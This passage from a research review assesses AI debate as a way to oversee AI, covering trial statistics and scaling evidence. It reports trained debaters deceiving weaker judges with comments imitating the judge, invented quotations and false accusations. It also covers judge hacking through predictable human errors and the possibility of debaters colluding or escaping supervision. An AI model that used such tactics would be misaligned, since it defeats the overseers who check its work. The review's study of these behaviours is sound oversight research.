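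The design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) could help isolate the effect of hearing a second side. Some participants saw an AI's answer to an exam question with an explanation of why it was correct, while others also saw an explanation of why it might be incorrect. The AI was right on four of each person's eight questions, so someone who always trusted it would score 50%. Adding a group that also read each side's reply to the other would show what rebuttal adds.

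In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024 for a training method in which a model picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is an evaluator's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Roger argued that open consultancy needs this training to be a strong baseline, because the training teaches the model to be convincing. Recchia and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used untrained versions, and Recchia and colleagues note that even these are hard to beat reliably.

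Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use of AI, but a judge may score well only because the model is honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often without supervising the model at all. The judge's score would fall sharply if a later model began to lie.

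It therefore helps to look separately at the questions where the expert chooses wrongly, as Kenton and colleagues did with model judges. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge did slightly worse if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

### Which explanations remain

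Judges do not need to ask questions or have special training for debate to help. Selecting good judges and adding one reply were not enough for debate to help in 2022. Poor debating remains a good explanation for why GPT-4's debates failed in 2023, and poor lying is the most likely reason the coding pilots found no benefit.

The difference in results between the 2022 and 2023 story trials remains unexplained. For the 2023 trial, the NYU group hid the story, recruited more skilled debaters, lengthened the debates and compared debate with consultancy instead of with quotations alone. Any of these changes could have produced the positive result. The new comparison could have done so even if debate worked no better than before.

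Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the story questions and debaters the same and letting only some judges read the story. Within each group, judges would see either the debaters' quotations alone, one consultant, two separate cases or a full debate. If judges did as well with the quotations alone as with the full debate, debate's value would come from making two opponents search for evidence, and judges could skip the arguments.

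## Why human judgments are noisier than model judgments

Human trials give uncertain results mainly because they collect few judgments. Past trials with only two groups of judges have often been too small to produce a clear result, and an experiment that varied both the format and the judges' access to the story would need eight groups. Human judges also differ in skill, learn as they go and sometimes lose concentration. Trials with model judges avoid much of this noise, but a model's response to a debate can be a poor guide to how people respond.

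### Sampling error

If judges would be right 80% of the time in the long run, a trial with 100 judgments might still find 76 or 85 correct by luck. The standard error measures how far a trial's result typically falls from the long-run figure. For a proportion p based on n independent judgments, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the 2023 NYU trial, judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates, which gives a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 154), or 3.0 percentage points. They were right in 74% of 96 human consultancies, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 4.5²), or 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval mentioned earlier, about zero to 20 points, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10-point difference.

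The rounded percentages imply about 130 correct verdicts in debate and 71 in consultancy. An ordinary test of two proportions then gives p = 0.04, as Michael and colleagues reported. With 129 correct debate verdicts, which also rounds to 84%, p would be 0.06. One different answer from one judge would have raised the p-value of the main result above the usual threshold of 0.05. A stricter version of the test, which accounts for counts being whole numbers, gives about 0.06 even with 130 correct debate verdicts.

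One different verdict would change the estimated advantage only from 10.5 points to 9.8, so the evidence for debate would be almost equally strong. But a reader who counts a trial as a success only when its p-value is below 0.05 would then count this one as a failure.

### How many judgments a trial needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of judgments needed in each condition is about:

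n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. The table shows the formula's results for a trial in which judges are right 74% of the time after consultancy.

| True accuracy after debate | Advantage over consultancy | Judgments needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
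| 79% | 5 points | about 1,125 |
| 84% | 10 points | about 257 |
| 89% | 15 points | about 101 |

With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the NYU trial had only about a 46% chance of finding a true 10-point advantage statistically significant. An observed advantage had to be at least about 10 points to be significant, so if the true advantage were 5 points, the trial would either miss it or show one at least twice as large.

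Testing eight groups with 257 judgments each would take over 2,000 judgments, more than twice as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their main test.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants to detect what statisticians call a medium effect. In a simple comparison of two groups who are right about half the time, that is a gap of 25 percentage points. They found a gap of about 9 points between debate and consultancy, so their trial, though large enough for its planned test, was too small to confirm a difference of that size.

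### Differences between judges

Some people are much better judges than others. In the NYU trial, each judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. The best two, who both co-wrote the study according to one co-author, made no mistakes in 36 debates.

Without those 36 debates, the other judges were right in about 94 of the remaining 118, or 80%. That is only 6 points above the 74% for consultancy, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.32).

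This calculation shows how much the result depends on a few people, but it is not a fair estimate of how well debate works without them:

- It removes the pair's debates but not their consultancies, so the two conditions no longer have comparable judges.
- It removes the pair as judges but not as debaters, and they may have argued in some of the remaining sessions.
- It picks out the best judges after the results are known, which always makes the remaining judges look worse.

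Luck may also explain part of the pair's record. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right each time, a particular pair would get all 36 debates right only about once in 500 trials. But 19 judges make 171 possible pairs, and nobody chose this one in advance, which makes its perfect record less surprising.

Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging, which left the difference barely significant. Their adjustment was fairer because it kept every session and estimated each judge's skill. Their estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below the middle would be right in about 80% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above it in about 90%. In consultancies with GPT-4, those figures are about 52% and 97%. The GPT-4 range is rough because it comes from only 76 sessions, but it suggests that the result of a small consultancy trial could depend heavily on who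 the judges are.

### Many judgments from a few people

The formula for the standard error assumes independent judgments. Two judgments by the same person are not fully independent, because a careful judge tends to be right both times. If each person makes m judgments, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the within-judge correlation, which measures how much more alike two judgments by the same person are than two by different people. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

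Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 people, or about 45 each. They did not report a within-judge correlation, so the table shows what several possible values would mean for the average accuracy across all 953.

| Within-judge correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 953 | none |
| 0.02 | 1.9 | 505 | 37% |
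| 0.05 | 3.2 | 296 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 175 | 133% |

Michael and colleagues estimated how much judges of human debates vary, and their estimate implies a correlation of about 0.02 between judgments by the same judge. Even a correlation that small would nearly halve the effective sample size of 953 judgments. The effect is weaker within a single condition, where each of the 21 judges made only about 11 judgments. A correlation of 0.05 would produce a design effect of about 1.5 there.

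Researchers can remove most of this extra uncertainty by comparing each judge's accuracy after debate with the same judge's accuracy after consultancy. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time after debate and 85% after consultancy, while another is right 80% and 70% of the time. Both gain 10 percentage points from debate. If each judges the same number of debates and consultancies, the difference in their skill does not affect the estimated gain.

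Every judge in the trial by Khan and colleagues worked in all four conditions. Differences in general skill therefore make the 88% accuracy after debate less certain, but they add little uncertainty to debate's 10-point lead over consultancy, because a skilled judge raises accuracy in both conditions. The lead is less certain if debate helps some judges much more than others. This probably happened to some extent, since the judges differed most in how well they handled dishonest consultants. At NYU, differences in skill only partly cancelled out, because people judged different numbers of sessions in each condition.

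Carro and colleagues gave each person only one question, which avoided repeated judgments, but they had to compare different people in each condition. The confidence interval for the change in debate judges' own accuracy was about 19 points wide, while the interval for the difference between debate judges and consultancy judges was about 30 points wide. People in the same group chat could influence each other, so the researchers treated each chat room as a unit when they tested the group discussion results.

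### Too few questions

Results also vary with the choice of questions, and adding judges does not remove this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, attributes the uncertainty in a test score to two sources, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers to each question. Collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the uncertainty from the second source.

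In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting six cuts it by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Khan and colleagues used 47 test questions. If the chance of a correct verdict after debate varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the estimate of accuracy on questions of that kind would have a standard error of 15/√47, or about 2.2 points, even with unlimited judges. They used the same questions in every condition, which removes part of this error from the comparison between debate and consultancy, because a hard question tends to lower accuracy in both.

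Mistakes on questions about the same story can also be related. When Miller corrected for this on two reading tests taken by Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled on one and rose by only 10% on the other. The NYU trial averaged almost three human debates per story. Verdicts on the same story varied about as much as verdicts overall (a variance of 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall), which suggests that the story did not largely determine whether the judge was right. With so few debates per story, a small effect is still possible.

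### Learning, fatigue and inattention

Judges improve with practice. This biases a trial if they finish one condition before starting another, as the COVID-19 judges did. Putting the conditions in random order turns this bias into noise. Khan and colleagues randomised the order of each judge's questions and withheld the correct answers during the test to limit learning.

A tired judge may skim a long exchange or guess, which can hide a real benefit of debate. Carro and colleagues kept the debaters' turns short partly for this reason.

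In the trial by Khan and colleagues, judges still sometimes selected one answer by accident when their written explanation supported the other. These accidents made up about 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% in consultancies, or only about five of the 953 judgments. In the NYU trial, judges misread or misunderstood the question in 17% of the debates they got wrong.

Random lapses by judges make debate look less useful than it is. Suppose attentive judges are right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but one judgment in ten is a random guess. Measured accuracy falls to 80.6% and 71.6%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 350 judgments per condition instead of 257.

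Ambiguous questions also add noise. If both answers are defensible, as NYU's debaters thought they were on about one question in ten, a verdict that matches the official answer is partly luck, whatever the format. Unlike fatigue, ambiguity affects model judges too, and researchers can reduce it for both by choosing questions more strictly.

Removing the recruits who agreed least with the others, as Khan and colleagues did, reduces noise almost by definition, because the remaining judges are more alike. It also limits the results to trained and screened annotators. A company that hired people without such screening could expect more variation and probably lower accuracy.

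### Why model judgments are cheaper

Michael said NYU's debates took about two person-hours per session. At that rate, a trial with 257 sessions in each of two conditions would take about 1,000 person-hours. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to go from first pilots to final results. At $35 an hour, Khan and colleagues must have paid their annotators more than $35,000.

Human trials can also run out of questions. Because people remember stories, Khan and colleagues could use each story only once, even across experiments. This restriction and their other filters left 200 questions for all their human experiments. A model judge retains nothing from earlier debates, so researchers can reuse a question in every condition, or show the model the same debate with the answers in the opposite order.

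Researchers can sometimes remove the randomness in a model's verdicts as well. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, they can read the probability it assigns to each answer instead of recording a single choice. In Miller's example this cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as collecting unlimited answers would.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from models. If judges were right 60% of the time, 507 independent judgments would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while 75,000 would give less than 0.2.

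However, the model decisions came from over 40 experiments that reused the same 100 pairs of statements, so the results are less precise than the total number of decisions suggests. Other language model evaluations have similar problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

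### Precise results can still be wrong

A trial with model judges can measure accurately how those models respond to debate and still be wrong about people. If researchers use it to estimate how much debate helps people, the expected squared error is:

expected squared error = bias² + standard error²

Bias here means the difference between the true effect on the model and the true effect on people. Suppose a human trial has no bias and a standard error of 5.4 points, while a model trial has a standard error of 0.5 points but a bias of 8. The typical error is 5.4 points for the human trial and about 8 for the model trial. More model judgments would not help, because they reduce only the standard error. If the bias were 2 points, the model trial would be more accurate, but researchers cannot know the bias without testing people.

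Two studies that used both human and model judges suggest that the bias can be large and go in either direction. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, debate led consultancy by 10 points with human judges but by 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge (76% against 54%), so an estimate based on the model judge would have been more than twice the benefit measured with people.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose by about 16 points after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068), while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that debate hurts judges or that it helps them, depending on the model. People probably gained more partly because the models already knew most of the answers and had less to learn from the debate.

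Model judges also have biases that collecting more judgments does not remove. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred longer arguments, were influenced by the order of the answers and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident. It was overconfident on the transcripts that people had judged, while people were underconfident after debates.

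Asking the same model several times helps only a little. Taking a majority vote among several GPT-4-Turbo judgments raised accuracy after debate by about 4 points, and using more than three votes didn't raise it further. In consultancy, voting made accuracy slightly worse. Pooling people's verdicts had helped more, though each person had read a different debate. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three judges to seven.

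Using different models is only a partial solution, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If this continues, agreement among strong model judges will become weaker evidence that they are right.

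*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in grading. Language models and another kind of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human graders, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

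Researchers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. This check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

People also share biases, such as the preference for longer arguments seen in the 2022 trials. If people will judge the debates, a trial needs to measure those biases too. Testing a particular model is more direct when a developer plans to use that model as the judge. The original plan for debate combines human and model judges by training models to predict human verdicts. Michael and colleagues propose collecting new human judgments as such a system moves to new subjects and its debaters improve, to detect when the model judge stops matching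 people or the debaters learn to exploit it.

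## What human trials can and cannot show about stronger debaters

The scaling claim is that a judge of fixed ability becomes more accurate as the debaters become more capable. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models acting as judges. Human trials have mostly tested debaters at a single skill level, so they can show that debate worked at that level but not whether it would work better with stronger debaters.

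Debate "works better" if judges are right more often after a debate, or if its accuracy advantage over consultancy grows. That advantage can grow without debate becoming more accurate if consultancy gets worse. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed a stricter standard that measures a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A judge who is right 90% of the time with mediocre debaters is weak evidence that a design meets this standard, because it depends on which answer wins once both sides have found their best arguments, and no trial has used debaters that good.

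### The persuasiveness curve

The best-known evidence for the scaling claim is a curve that Khan and colleagues produced using language models as judges. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts a debater wrote before submitting the most persuasive one, and by sometimes having another model criticise a draft first. GPT-4-Turbo judged a tournament between the debaters. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a debater gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. These ratings depend only on which debater the judge picks, so they require no answer key.

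They then used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, E_C for debates in which it defended the correct answer and E_I for debates in which it defended the wrong one. When two copies of the same debater meet, these ratings predict how often the judge will be right:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C) / 400))

If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends a wrong one, the judge should be right 64% of the time. If the gap is 200 points, the judge should be right 76% of the time. Adding 100 points to both ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy, so a stronger debater helps the judge only if it has improved more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

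The better debaters in the tournament had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer, and when copies of them debated a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate. The pattern also held with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than either.

In consultancy, more persuasive experts made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so choosing the most persuasive draft mainly strengthened their case for wrong answers.

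Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a consultant always wins, the judge is right half the time. If the consultant wins 80% of the time, the judge can be at most 70% accurate, which happens when the judge believes every honest consultant and 60% of the dishonest ones. Debate between equally persuasive debaters has no such limit, because each wins half of its debates overall however persuasive both become. Debate's lead over consultancy would therefore tend to grow with persuasiveness even if accuracy after debate stayed the same.

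### What human judges have seen

In the main human test by Khan and colleagues, every debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo submitting the best of 16 drafts, so the test covered only one level of debater strength, the highest in the study. People were less accurate in a separate experiment with weaker models, which fits the claim that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger. Neither experiment tested debaters stronger than GPT-4-Turbo.

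The 2023 NYU trial had debaters at two skill levels. Judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 84% of debates between people, who were the better debaters. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from −4 to 16. Judges were 2 points less accurate with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 argued, and 10 points more accurate when people did. The interval for that 12-point change runs from about −4 to 28, and half of the change came from judges doing worse with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants.

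GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than skill. For example, it was used only in the last months of the trial, and it often revealed the truth when questioned.

Comparing trials from different years is even less reliable. Judges were right in 78% of debates with GPT-4, 88% with GPT-4-Turbo, 70% with GPT-4o and 58% with Claude Opus 4.5, in order of the debaters' release. The questions also changed, from stories with verified quotations to COVID-19 claims and then to unfamiliar technologies, so these figures are weak evidence that debate has become much worse since 2024.

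### How much data a trend needs

A trial of the scaling claim would keep the questions and judges the same and vary only the debaters. The table shows how many judgments such a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting effects of various sizes, using the same approximation as before and assuming independent judgments. Accuracy after consultancy is 74% throughout.

| Effect to detect | Groups | Judgments per group | Total |
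|---|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy, 84% against 74% | 2 | 257 | 514 |
| Stronger debaters raise accuracy after debate from 79% to 89% | 2 | 207 | 414 |
| Stronger debaters raise debate's lead from 5 to 15 points | 4 | 509 | about 2,000 |
| Stronger debaters raise debate's lead from 7.5 to 12.5 points | 4 | 2,046 | about 8,200 |

Detecting a 10-point change in debate's lead takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a 10-point lead. The change is a difference between two differences, so it includes sampling error from four groups instead of two. This doubles the variance, so each group needs twice as many judgments, and there are twice as many groups.

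Testing only whether judges' accuracy after debate rises with debater skill is much cheaper, because it needs no consultancy groups. But a trial with only two levels of skill cannot show whether accuracy peaks between them. If judges were right 78% of the time with weak debaters, 88% with better ones and 80% with the best, a trial that compared only the weakest and the best would show a small gain but not the decline from 88% to 80%.

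### Can model judges stand in for people?

Model judges can supply thousands of judgments at each level of skill, so researchers have mostly used them to study the trend. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the persuasiveness experiment on a wider range of tasks. They compared five debaters, ranging from the small open model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. The debates consisted only of opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged them.

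Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found. On mathematics, logic and other tasks with no hidden text, accuracy showed no clear trend as debaters got stronger. Choosing the best of four drafts made the debater more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising and said a key uncertainty was whether people can follow and judge the arguments of an AI far more capable than themselves.

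Two later studies gave human and model judges similar tasks. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues showed debates about COVID-19 to ordinary models and to models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. The models imitating people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for ordinary models and 70.1% for human judges.

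The imitations might make good judges, but they are poor substitutes for people in an experiment because they would overstate human accuracy by about 8 points. The ordinary models matched people's average accuracy almost exactly, but that is weak evidence that they judge as people do. Two judges who are each right on 70% of true-or-false claims will agree on only 40% of them if they never err on the same claim.

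Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after debates about little-known technologies. People gained, while most models did not.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

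Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each technology, to test whether debate could change it. People who began with a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The best result for a model with a false belief was Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models were told both to keep their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so some may have been following these instructions instead of weighing the arguments.

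Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models too far below them. If so, the scaling claim is true only up to a point, because better debaters would help a fixed judge only until the judge could no longer evaluate their arguments. Human judges did benefit from debates by Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody varied the gap in ability between them and the debaters, so the results cannot show how close they were to that point.

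### Holding the debaters fixed and changing the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the opposite comparison, which helps to explain the mixed results. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they studied how debate outcomes depend on the general ability of both the debaters and the judge. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

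On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but debaters did not get better at defeating the judges as they became more capable. The results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

This is weaker than the scaling claim, which predicts that better debaters make a judge more accurate. It is still encouraging because it suggests a judge can remain accurate against more persuasive debaters. But the improvement came from better judges, and people will not become more capable nearly as fast as AI systems. If the same pattern held for people, their accuracy would stay roughly where it is now.

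Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance that trusted models could supervise stronger ones in a chain, with each newly supervised model supervising the next. The chain fails if any step fails, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For a final model rated 400 points above the first supervisor, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about 91% of the time, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate. It was between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games, in which models had to detect deception, find sabotaged code or prevent a simulated escape. The chances were lower for even stronger systems. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters really compete, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

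In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what makes a debater useful to a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a weaker model as the judge.

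The critic made the judge significantly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in three pairs and had no effect in two. In those three pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. A large gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not guarantee that debate would help. Debate had no effect when the debater solved 65% of the programming problems and the judge 52%, but it helped in a pair with a narrower gap, 74% and 65%.

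According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. When debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests why stronger debaters might not help a passive judge. Human trials could usefully record both judges' verdicts and how often they check what debaters tell them.

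### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of several drafts is only a rough substitute for training, which can teach a model new ways to win. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote solutions in some sessions and criticised them in others. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the votes determined the reward. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

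Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, whereas they stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. The share of correct solutions with a critic peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, and it did not decline afterwards.

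This tests the scaling claim more directly than a tournament does, because the debaters improved while the judge stayed the same. Debate mostly kept the judge's reliability from declining, but did not steadily improve it. Preventing a decline matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver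 reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though the replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

Another experiment used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic easily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge. A more capable debater may therefore know the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge of it.

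Kenton and colleagues say other teams report mixed results from similar experiments. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Instead of training debaters, Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the most persuasive of several drafts. They found that adding a critic helped, but making the critic more persuasive added little.

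### Judge hacking and human error

Human judges' mistakes are more dangerous when a debater can predict them. A dishonest debater can't plan for random mistakes, but if a judge reliably misunderstands a certain kind of claim, the debater can steer the discussion toward it.

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this concern to recursive debates, in which the debaters narrow a large question down to one small claim for the judge to settle. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic human errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a judge's average accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the claims a hostile debater can steer the debate to.

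For example, suppose a judge reliably gets 5% of small claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward any of 20 claims. The chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A trial that picked claims at random would report 95% accuracy, but a debater who could find the claims the judge gets wrong would win most of the time. Stronger dishonest debaters would win more often, because they could reach more claims and predict the judge better.

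Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries might reduce the risk. In the same example, if three jurors have independent blind spots, the majority gets only 0.7% of claims wrong, and the chance that at least one of the 20 claims fools the jury falls to about 14%. If all three share the same blind spots, the chance remains 64%.

Carro and colleagues found that panels of model judges also did better when their members differed. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models, and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the different models alone. No debater in the study was trying to exploit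 the panel, and the researchers did not test whether a diverse human jury would resist a debater who was.

Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that some human errors are predictable. Rhetorical tricks moved people toward whichever side used them, but the order of the speeches had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Researchers can randomise the order, but this does not remove the influence of a debater's style.

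Only 30% of participants identified which side had used a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An honest opponent who exposed the trick might therefore help, although people who notice tricks may already be more careful judges. The researchers had told their debaters which tricks to use, so the study does not show that training would produce them. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training did produce similar tactics against a model judge, but none of these studies trained debaters against human judges.

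### The optimistic reading

Optimists can point to the errors in the successful human trials. In the 2024 story debates, poor quotations by the honest side contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts. If better debaters removed all of those errors and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise from 88% to about 96%. Dishonest debaters would improve too, but they would still have less evidence to quote. The story usually contains lines that support the correct answer, and even a skilled debater cannot add genuine quotations to support a wrong one.

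Debate doesn't have to keep improving to be worth using. If people's accuracy after debates stayed at 88% while a lone adviser became steadily better at misleading them, debate would become more valuable as AI systems improved. The model-judge experiments support this possibility better than they support a steady rise in accuracy. Debaters' ability made little difference in the study by Engels and colleagues, and debate kept a judge reliable for longer during training.

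This argument is most convincing for questions that a judge can settle by looking at evidence. It assumes that honest debaters will keep finding that evidence and that judges will recognise it.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can reply that debaters may have an advantage when defending the truth partly because developers train models to be honest. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not suit deceptive models. A model trained to win could lose its reluctance to lie, and the dishonest side would then improve faster than the honest one. Judges could become less accurate as debaters grow more persuasive than the strongest in the tournament.

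The clearest upward trends also come from tasks where the judge lacks a text that the debaters have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on tasks where the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, which are closer to the long-run problem. More capable debaters could also build longer arguments with errors that no honest opponent can locate, as in the physics debates.

More human trials would not remove this doubt completely, because researchers would still have to extrapolate to questions that no person can check. That extrapolation would be more reasonable if judges were more accurate with the stronger of today's debaters, but the trend could still end if debaters found a new way to exploit judges.

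Much of the disagreement is about the errors, such as judges misreading a debate, that would remain if honest debaters stopped missing evidence. Pooling several verdicts would remove most of these errors if they were random, but if most people would make the same mistakes, a trained debater could learn to cause them. The 2024 story trial cannot show which kind they are, because each judge read a different debate.
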